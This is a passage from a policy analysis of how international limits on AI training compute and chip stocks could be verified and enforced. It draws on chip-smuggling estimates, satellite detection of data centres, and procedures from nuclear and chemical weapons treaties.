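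Breaches close to the cap would be deniable in most cases. A government accused of exceeding the limit by 10 per cent could dispute the utilisation, the type of operation or the stages that count. Good access would reduce disputes over utilisation, and careful drafting would reduce the other two. Small excesses matter little in themselves because, as Baker and colleagues note, small differences in computation usually produce small differences in what a model can do. The greater danger is that governments treat a doubtful excess as proof of bad faith, as the US government did with Soviet tests near 150 kilotons.

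A training run on undeclared hardware would be deniable as long as nobody found the hardware. If the treaty required the owner to declare such a cluster, finding it would show that the declaration was false. It would not by itself show that anyone had exceeded the cap. The owner could claim to have used the chips for weather forecasting or to train only small models, and could have erased the records.

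It may also be unclear who was responsible. A developer in one country can rent chips in another, from a company based in a third. Baker and colleagues propose making cloud companies and host governments report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report would count against them. That would help if the developer were a large customer of a single company, but less if it had divided its work among many companies, each of which saw only an ordinary order.

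### Whether proof would come in time

Under a simple cap, a run breaks no rule until its total compute passes the limit. The 20,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation reach the limit of 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the 87th day. On the 80th day, even inspectors who could see everything would find no violation, and could object only that they expected the run to pass the limit. A duty to declare the planned size of a run in advance would give them something to check before then.

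A run on a larger cluster passes the limit sooner, on the ninth day with 200,000 of the same chips. Under a cap of 10^24, the smaller cluster crosses it after 35 hours and the larger one after 3.5 hours. Baker and colleagues note that parties could check declarations every few months or every few days, with the cost rising roughly in proportion to the frequency. A short run could end before a quarterly check detected it.

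Copying V3's 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take under a minute over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data centre. Their device would leave evidence of the transfer, but inspectors might not examine it until days or weeks later. Someone with physical access could also carry the model out on a few drives.

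Past disputes moved much more slowly. The United States took about six years from the first 9M729 tests it knew of to a public accusation, and the Soviet Union did not concede the Krasnoyarsk violation until six years after the United States raised it. Those delays were tolerable partly because governments could still bargain over the missiles and the radar, and Gorbachev could have the radar torn down. A government that admitted to an illegal training run could delete the model in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not reliably confirm that it had kept no copy.

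Chips that blocked forbidden training runs would avoid the problem of late proof, because they would prevent the breach. Engineers have not yet built chips that could reliably do this against a government trying to break them. Until they do, whistleblowers may give the earliest warning, since staff can know what a run is for before it passes any limit.

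## Would a breach of a chip-stock limit be clear or deniable?

A limit on chip stocks would avoid most arguments about utilisation and training stages, because it would restrict how many chips a state holds, whatever they are used for. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could check a cap on ownership with only declarations of who owns which clusters and assurance that no large undeclared clusters exist. They would not have to see anyone's models, code or data. Ownership declarations reveal where the data centres are, which could help a rival choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based despite a similar risk.

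A breach of a chip-stock limit would be hard to establish because the stock is hard to count. The parties would have to agree on what to count before they could accuse each other of exceeding the limit.

### What goes into the count

An agreement would have to define which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, considers only chips made for AI. It leaves open whether a large enough collection of consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could also break an agreement. A narrow definition keeps the count manageable but gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just outside it. When the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed a new chip for China, the H20, that complied with them.

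Chips also differ in speed, so the parties need a conversion rate. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The measured size of a chip stock can depend heavily on the measure used. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H200, which matches the H100 on Epoch AI's measure. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the H20 moves data to and from memory so quickly that it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, puts China's legal purchases of H20s at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 1.5 million physical chips. A treaty that measured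 inference speed might count the same chips as 1.5 million H100-equivalents or more, a roughly sevenfold increase without any concealment.

The parties must then decide which country's limit each chip counts toward. A Chinese company might train a model on chips that a Singaporean firm owns and keeps in Malaysia. A treaty could assign those chips by location (Malaysia), owner (Singapore) or user (China). Location is the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit a building, whereas companies often keep their rental contracts secret. But under that rule, a state that had reached its limit could rent more computing power abroad. The loophole would be smaller if the host country had a limit too, because the rented chips would count toward it.

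Chips that have been sold but aren't yet running are another source of confusion. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. Most of the other 4 million were presumably in half-built servers, on their way to customers or waiting for a building. If one government counted sales and another counted working chips, their totals would differ by about a fifth even if both were honest. Sales figures also leave out chips that manufacturers have made but not yet sold.

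Some chips break, and owners scrap others as they age. If a state with a million chips could write off 2 per cent a year without proof, it could hide 20,000 working chips annually by reporting them as scrapped. Inspectors could watch the destruction, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty. That would not help with chips scrapped before the agreement, because an honest owner may have no proof that they were destroyed.

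### Counting from the factory and from the ground

Inspectors could start with production, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could compare these companies' records with one another. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* already converts chip sales into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they require. If a factory bought memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 80,000, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference.

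The main gap in foreign records is the chips China makes itself. The American think tank IFP estimates that a US rule on sales to China could permit exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, and that these would provide about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in a year. This implies domestic production equivalent to roughly 250,000 H200s a year. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or their suppliers to count the domestic chips.

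Another way to count chips is to start with the data centers that house them. Epoch AI's researchers learn of possible sites from news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then study satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They confirm the details with building permits and company documents.

Koopmanschap and Barten combine Epoch AI's figures from both ends. They report that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, and that the facilities it had located held 15 per cent. Two of these figures need correcting. Epoch AI's total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The 15 per cent seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), when the world total was about 15 million, and the share has risen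 a great deal since:

| Date | Share of the world's AI computing power at sites Epoch AI had located |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 15 per cent, at 13 American sites |
| 31 March 2026 | 26 per cent (5.2 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents) |
| 16 September 2026 | 44 per cent, at 86 sites |
| 3 December 2026 | 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 |

The share tripled in thirteen months largely because researchers looked for more sites, so the early figure reflects how far one small organisation had searched more than how many data centres could be found. A government with its own satellites and spies would presumably find more.

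On the other hand, most of the sites are in the United States, and their owners were not trying to hide them. A state with a secret data centre would not announce it or publish the permits. The only site in China on a list that Epoch AI published in mid-2026 was Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 12 per cent of the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China.

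Chip owners are easier to identify than the buildings that house the chips, partly because there are few large owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. After subtracting the traced chips and China's chips, Koopmanschap and Barten count 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

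### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on nearly half of American commercial buildings.

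The authors warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis. The computer program behind it found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish where detection starts to fail, and intelligence agencies may do better. The test also included no deliberately disguised sites. The authors think that, with active concealment, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

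Some larger sites appear hard to assess even when nobody disguises them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI also warns that it may overlook many sites below 100 megawatts, although the supposed limit of detection is 10 megawatts. The two figures are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than knowing which of a country's millions of buildings to photograph. Satellite images may also reveal a data centre without showing whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers.

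### What a small error could hide

A 1 per cent error in a count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 202,000, enough to fill twenty sites of 10,000 each. If all of them were in one country with a limit of one million, the error would be about 20 per cent of that limit.

Larger errors have already happened. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April its researchers removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total, from the "other" owners category because they had failed to subtract Oracle's chips. Anyone searching that category for hidden data centres would have been looking for a hundred sites' worth of chips that did not exist. Treaty inspectors with access to company records should make fewer such mistakes, but they would also have to examine many more records.

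Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with such gaps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian uranium or plutonium to weapons. For each plant it compares the material that should be there with what the operator measures:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurements of plutonium in liquids, powders and waste are never exact, so a plant's records rarely match its measured stock. A large plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. An error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant could not account for 206 kilograms, about 3 per cent of the plutonium it had separated since 1977. Within months, Japan rechecked its estimates and reduced the gap to 59 kilograms. Even the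 original gap did not show that anyone had stolen or diverted plutonium.

Chips should be easier to account for, because they are separate objects that manufacturers can number. If a register lists every chip, inspectors can ask about specific missing chips instead of arguing about measurement error. A party could still claim that it lost them in a fire or mislabelled a shipment.

When a plant's nuclear material accounts don't balance, the IAEA can have the plant's whole stock measured again, but Baker and colleagues note that this takes a lot of time and money. Recounting the chips in a data centre would be simpler, though it would cover only that site.

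### Smuggling to China

American export controls are a real-world test of how well outsiders can count hidden chips. The United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Although this is not a treaty limit, investigators must likewise find out how many chips a country has obtained in secret.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It made two separate estimates and averaged them.

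A breach could start with chips leaving legal channels. Epoch AI's researchers added up the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their median guess was that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but they allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had found 150,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

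The other estimate starts with sellers inside China. Reporters found dozens of them and asked some how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by an annual volume per seller that ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, also gives estimates, but only for 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended them to 2025.

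| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, chips leaving legal channels | to the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, sales within China | to the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
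| Epoch AI, combined | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These figures are not fully independent, so their similarity is limited evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers from CNAS. Epoch AI's figure for chips leaving legal channels is the most independent check, but it depends heavily on the guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

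Large-scale smuggling almost certainly took place. American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. But courts have not yet tested most of the allegations in Epoch AI's database. One of the better-established cases is that of Hao Global, an American firm. A plea deal supports the conclusion that chips reached China, but the case accounts for only 1,776 of them.

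Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Reporters had already met so many sellers that this was hard to believe, but denials are more plausible in some individual cases. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, or in warehouses and data centres that the survey did not reach. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China.

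Suppose China had agreed to hold no more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, it had made or legally bought about 1.1 million. Adding the low estimate of smuggling brings the total to 1.4 million, within the limit, but the central estimate brings it to 1.8 million and the high estimate to 2.7 million, both over the limit. Outsiders could be nearly certain that smuggling had happened and still be unable to prove a breach.

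Such a breach might also be unintended. Private dealers brought in many of the chips, and a government would leave any chips it did not know about out of an honest declaration. Selling these chips is legal in China, which is one reason reporters could find and interview the dealers. If China accepted a limit, it would have a reason to ban the trade, and the remaining sellers would be much harder to find.

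### Checking where a chip is

If every chip reported its location, investigators would not need to guess how much smuggling they had missed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes three verification methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Inspectors can visit a data centre, which works well but requires many staff. An auditor can direct an employee through the building on a video call, which is cheaper but easier to fake, especially with AI-generated video. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply.

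The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so its reply reaches a server there at least 45 milliseconds after the server sends a query. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, so that a cheat cannot put a different device near the server to answer for it. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

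This method can show that a declared chip is roughly where its owner says it is. If a chip does not reply, the method cannot show whether it is in Beijing, in storage or broken. Avellar notes that the method helps little during shipping and storage, when smugglers would be most likely to divert chips. Older chips may also lack the security features it needs. Still, investigators could use a list of the chips that did not reply to decide which buyers to question first.

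According to Avellar, the American agency that enforces the export controls was struggling even with its existing checks as of July 2026, because it had a small budget and outdated technology. Location checks would have helped with Megaspeed only if its chips had been responding to them since delivery.

### A large site, missing chips and small hidden sites

A large data centre that puts a state far over its limit would be a clear violation. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio held about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026. If the United States had agreed to a limit of 500,000, this site alone would have exceeded it. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times in five. Dividing 760,000 by 1.4 gives about 540,000, which is still over the limit.

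A breach close to the limit would be harder to establish from outside, because any estimate of the number of chips depends on their type. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing a building's power supply by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need. If that equipment adds 74 per cent to a chip's own consumption, a building with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 82,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 uses more power but does over twice as much work, so the same building filled with B200s would have the computing capacity of about 130,000 H100s. The owner could also say that half the halls were still empty.

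Inspectors inside the building could settle most questions about the number of chips by checking serial numbers against the declaration, much as New START inspectors checked missiles against a declared list. A state that refused to let inspectors in would leave its chip count in doubt, as Russia did with its warhead count.

It would be easy to show that chips were missing but hard to show why. Both sides might agree that 50,000 were missing while the accused party blamed delays, breakages or a clerical error. Repeated shortfalls over several years would be stronger evidence, because honest mistakes should sometimes leave a party with more chips than its records show, whereas hiding chips always leaves it with fewer. The best evidence would be a chip that the party had reported destroyed but that later turned up in a working server, because breakage could no longer explain its absence.

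Many small hidden sites would probably be the most deniable way to exceed a limit. They would not look unusual in satellite images, and each would need few staff. But each additional site gives investigators another chance to find one. If each of twenty sites had a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year, and the chances were independent, investigators would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first year and an 87 per cent chance within two. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, twenty sites of 10 megawatts would also cost about $6 billion, which would be hard to spend without leaving records.

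Finding one hidden site might not prove that a state was over its limit. A state that had declared 900,000 chips against a limit of one million could have ten hidden sites of 10,000 chips each and still be within the limit. Investigators would have to find eleven such sites to prove that the state was over it.

### New chips and chips already sold

A limit on new chips would be much easier to enforce because chip manufacturing is concentrated. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory to a declared site, hidden stocks could grow only through theft or secret production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, because such factories are too large and complex. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is a serious omission because China makes some of its own chips.

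Tracking new chips would not account for the millions already sold. When an agreement began, inspectors would have to search for undeclared chips using incomplete sales records, and perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips would have been smuggled. If production kept growing, the chips they missed would become a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. A strict limit would stop that growth, so the hidden chips would stay important for longer. Better algorithms would also let the owners of hidden chips do more with them.

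Hidden chips wear out, and under a good tracking system their owners could not easily replace them. The advantage from cheating would therefore probably be greatest in the first few years, when chip records would also be least reliable. Governments could reduce this problem by starting to register chips before they agree on any limit, which would leave inspectors with fewer chips to find later. Avellar suggests that the methods used to enforce export controls could serve as a trial for future agreements.

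## Rules that turn doubt into a definite breach

If inspectors find a chip whose serial number is missing from a party's register, the party has broken its duty to register chips, whatever it was using the chip for. This is a procedural breach. A substantive breach is an act the treaty exists to prevent, such as an illegal training run. Drafters can add procedural duties so that an accuser can prove a breach even when it cannot prove a substantive one.

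### Breaches of procedure

A refused inspection, a missing declaration, a broken seal and an unregistered chip are fairly easy to establish, because an inspector only has to check what happened against a written requirement.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains many rules that would turn doubt into a definite breach. Within 120 days, each party would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, giving the chips' location, type, quantity and any serial numbers. Each party would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. An undeclared cluster of 100 H100s would be a breach even if nobody had switched it on.

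To help whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to regularly send staff on short visits to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody stood out. If a developer stopped sending people, inspectors would know at once.

A treaty could also require owners to account for any chip that fails to respond to a location check, whatever the reason. Avellar notes that such mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

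Baker and colleagues say that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The penalty for such a procedural breach is hard to set. If it is lighter than the penalty for an illegal training run, a cheat will refuse inspection, but equal penalties would punish a state as a cheat even when it refuses in order to protect an unrelated secret.

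### From a power reading to a missed deadline

A hypothetical treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and puts sealed power meters in declared data centres. The owner of one of these centres says its 20,000 H100s are answering users' questions with an existing model. Their power use normally rises by day and falls at night, but for nine days they draw a steady 13 megawatts, close to their maximum of 14. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could have performed 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, about six times the limit.

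The reading alone proves little. The owner may have been testing its cooling system or running a climate simulation, or the meter may be faulty. If the treaty contained only the cap, the parties could argue about this for years. Suppose it also sets deadlines:

1. On day 1, inspectors send a written question about the reading. The owner has 48 hours to answer and supply its records.
2. On day 3, the owner replies that it was testing the cooling system. Its records agree, which an honest owner's would, but so would a careful cheat's.
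3. On day 4, inspectors ask to enter the building, check serial numbers and have a secure facility repeat a few randomly chosen computations. The owner has 72 hours to admit them. It may cover or remove secret material first, but it must leave some way of doing the checks.
4. On day 7, the owner turns the inspectors away, saying that the building is doing military work. It offers no alternative, and the deadline passes.

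The inspectors still don't know whether anyone trained a model, but they can prove that the party broke its promise of access.

| Question | Illegal training run | Missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Did something happen? | Power use was unusual | Nobody let the inspectors in |
| What was it? | Training, a test or other work | A refusal |
| Who did it? | The owner or one of its customers | The party that had promised access |
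| Does it cross the legal line? | Only if the total exceeded 10^24 FLOP | Yes, 72 hours had passed |
| Can the evidence be shown to others? | A meter reading and an inference | The request, the receipt and the reply |

The second column is this simple only if the treaty says when the time limit begins, which excuses count, and what an owner must offer in place of full access. Scher and colleagues' draft requires "timely access" while parties gather their chips into declared sites. An accused party could dispute what "timely" means unless an annex set a limit in hours.

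Honest parties also miss deadlines. If 200 data centres each had a 1 per cent chance of an odd reading in any week, inspectors would send about 104 questions a year. If honest owners missed 2 per cent of the deadlines for answering, through floods, strikes or lost messages, they would commit about two procedural breaches a year, so a treaty that ended at the first missed deadline would not last long.

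### Type rules, presumptions and margins

Drafters can also simplify the substantive rule, usually by forbidding or counting some things that do no harm. Under SALT II, the unratified agreement of 1979, once a party had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted towards the limit on multiple-warhead missiles. An accuser needed to observe only one test, rather than inspect every missile. This rule disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which had single-warhead versions of some of these missiles and had to count them as if they carried several.

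A similar type rule could cover the proposed "inference-only" chips. If anyone used one to train a model above an agreed size, the parties would treat every chip of that design as a training chip. Inspectors would not have to find out what each owner had done. But one laboratory's software workaround could make a million chips illegal at once, even if nearly all of them had been used only for inference, so owners would need time to surrender the chips or put them under monitoring.

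The parties must also agree on what counts as the same type, because a chip maker could otherwise change a minor component and claim to have a new design. The INF Treaty had a type rule for launchers, but it did not settle the 9M729 dispute because outsiders could not tell which missile had flown in which test.

A presumption decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so a party could not hide chips by reporting them as scrapped. Honest owners would lose a little computing power. If a party at its limit of a million chips lost 2 per cent a year, and certification took three months, about 5,000 dead chips would count towards that limit at any time.

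The same draft settles the argument over 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic by counting operations in whichever way gives the higher total. It also presumes that anyone who develops AI outside the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove intent. Under its most drastic presumption, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify well enough. Since the tools for checking workloads are unfinished, this could shut down a lot of harmless computing in the early years.

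Another device is to set the limit well below the level that matters. Suppose outsiders can estimate a run's size to within a factor K. A legal run at the limit L might look as large as K × L, while a dangerous run of size D might look as small as D / K. Inspectors can always tell them apart if:

K × L < D / K, or L < D / K²

If runs become dangerous at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and K is 1.6, the limit must be below about 2.3 × 10^25. With a limit of 2 × 10^25, the parties could agree to accuse a developer only when the estimate for its run exceeds 3.2 × 10^25. They would then accuse every developer whose run was dangerous and none that kept to the limit. Some runs over the limit would go unpunished, but all of them would be below the dangerous size.

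The drawback is that developers give up every run between 2 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which by assumption would have been safe. Scher and colleagues accept a much larger sacrifice. They count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than their limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they chose that limit partly as a buffer against better algorithms. A buffer is needed because, at the rate of algorithmic progress they cite, the dangerous size in this example drops to 2 × 10^25 FLOP within a year, which eliminates the margin.

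### What to do with an ambiguous finding

Studies of AI verification often say little about what should follow a suspicious finding. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses, and the power reading could lead to any of them.

The mildest response to a suspected breach is to request clarification, ideally through a permanent consultative commission. This takes little effort and may resolve within a day any doubt caused by a faulty meter, but a violator can answer with a plausible false explanation.

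Inspectors could next open a focused investigation of the building, interviewing more of its staff and repeating a larger share of its computations. They would not have the resources to do this everywhere. The investigation would also burden the owner, which gives honest owners a reason to keep good records.

If doubts remained, inspectors could ask for more intrusive checks. A test that normally reports only pass or fail might release more detail, or the parties might let more people read the owner's declarations. As a last resort, inspectors would read the developer's code themselves. More detail can resolve the doubt, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of data might reveal an algorithm.

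In an extreme case, inspectors could demand a precautionary pause, in which the owner turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would prevent a suspected run on those clusters from finishing, which matters because a finished model is easy to copy. A pause would not stop runs on hidden clusters, and it would be expensive. A rival might also raise dubious alarms to force one.

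Finally, the other parties could respond to an ambiguous finding by imposing part of the penalty, or by imposing the whole penalty with some probability. If ambiguous findings carried no penalty, a state could commit many small violations and keep each one ambiguous. Suppose a cheating state receives an ambiguous finding in six years out of ten, an honest state receives one in one year out of ten, and each finding carries a penalty of 10 units. Cheating states then lose an average of 6 units a year and honest states lose 1. The penalty deters any cheating worth less than 5 units a year, but it also punishes honest states for violations they did not commit.

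Daley likewise wants a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. He thinks the parties should settle these in advance. A government that has to invent a response during a crisis may find reasons to do nothing.

### The test ban's unused procedures

The 1996 nuclear test ban has detailed deadlines of this kind, but no state can use them until the treaty enters into force. The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) reproduces them. A member that suspects another of testing can ask it directly for an explanation, and the suspected member must reply within 48 hours. The member asking can also go through the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, and can request a council meeting if the answers don't satisfy it.

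A member can request an on-site inspection at any time. The accused has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval takes 30 votes, and the accused may speak but not vote. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, while short-lived traces of an explosion remain. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires members to issue inspectors' visas within 48 hours of an application.

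The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. A member that ignores a deadline for correcting a problem can lose its rights under the treaty. If the council finds an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to request another inspection.

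*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that the ban contains no routine duties to declare or report anything, so a party has few procedures to breach until somebody accuses it. During the negotiations, diplomats disagreed about whether consultation must come before an inspection, and the final text says only that members should "whenever possible" make "every effort" to resolve their concerns first. Diplomats started drafting guidelines for these consultations in 2002 and shelved them a year later.

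Osugi considers how these provisions might have applied to the event near Lop Nur in June 2020. The United States could have sought clarification from China or requested an inspection. If it had requested an inspection on the day of the event, inspectors would have reached China by 28 June, when more than a third of any xenon-133 would still have remained. Instead, more than five years passed before the United States first accused China of testing on that date.

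Even a prompt inspection might not have settled the matter. Chalmers and Wingo cite a finding by the US National Academy of Sciences that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. That covers the 200 to 400 tons that SWP calculates for a decoupled test, but not the 10 tons that the signal suggests at face value. The treaty also limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction, so a single area could not have included the published locations of both signals, which are 59 kilometres apart. Before any inspection, 30 council members would have had to vote for it based on data from one distant station. The Academy conceded that the council might demand so much evidence that it would never approve an inspection.

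States could use some of these ideas before the treaty takes effect. Chalmers and Wingo suggest voluntary declarations and visits at test sites, which would build some confidence without a formal accusation.

### Refusals and excuses

In 1993 the IAEA used North Korea's refusal of access against it. North Korea had told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's analysis of samples suggested several operations, and American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The agency asked to inspect the two sites in February, but North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

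The agency could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had, but it could show that North Korea had failed to admit inspectors as required. On 1 April, less than two months after the request, the agency's board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. By then North Korea had announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got into the two sites to settle the plutonium question, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

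Syria's failure to follow an instruction had a similar effect. Chalmers and Wingo recount that the organisation overseeing the Chemical Weapons Convention found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017. Its executive council told Syria to declare its weapons and production sites properly. When Syria submitted no corrected declaration, the member states suspended some of its rights in 2021, without having to prove exactly what it was hiding.

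A duty to answer is much weaker than a duty to give access, because the accused can meet it with almost any answer. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, 45 states used the Chemical Weapons Convention's formal procedure to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia replied by questioning whether the poison was a Novichok nerve agent, although analysis by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had found one. It also circulated confidential correspondence and sent its own questions. Two years earlier, when Britain asked through ordinary diplomatic channels about the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal, Russia complained that Britain should have used the formal procedure.

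Asking privately sometimes works better than setting a public deadline. Britain reported in 2003 that after it approached other members informally and confidentially, some corrected their declarations and others invited British officials to visit a site. A public deadline makes such corrections harder, because fixing an error then looks like admitting a violation.

In these cases, and when Russia refused New START inspections and blamed sanctions, the procedural rule let the accuser establish a breach but did not get inspectors into the site. A government can still refuse access if it expects the penalty to be bearable or is willing to leave the treaty.

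### Secrets and the standard of proof

The access that removes doubt can also expose secrets, so states may reject a duty to grant it while a treaty is still being negotiated. Daley notes that someone checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings serve its military. A rival could store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

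Daley thinks these fears reinforce themselves. A state that worries about spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the worry about spying worse. Better monitoring technology may not break the cycle, since it also helps the monitor learn things it was not supposed to.

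Demands for proof have no natural stopping point because how much proof is enough is a political choice, as Daley finds in Gallagher's history. His example is the argument over decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the gas from escaping.

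Procedural rules do not remove this choice, because somebody still has to decide whether an excuse is good enough and whether to act on a missed deadline. In Scher and colleagues' draft, challenge inspections are approved by an Executive Council, which begins with two members, the United States and China, and takes its proactive decisions by consensus. If the consensus rule applies to those inspections, either country could veto an inspection of itself. The test ban avoids this by denying the accused country a vote.

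Daley's main proposal is filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else that monitoring might reveal. The inspected state would be able to check what the monitoring system had collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore its secrets. Researchers have shown how to limit disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a determined government.

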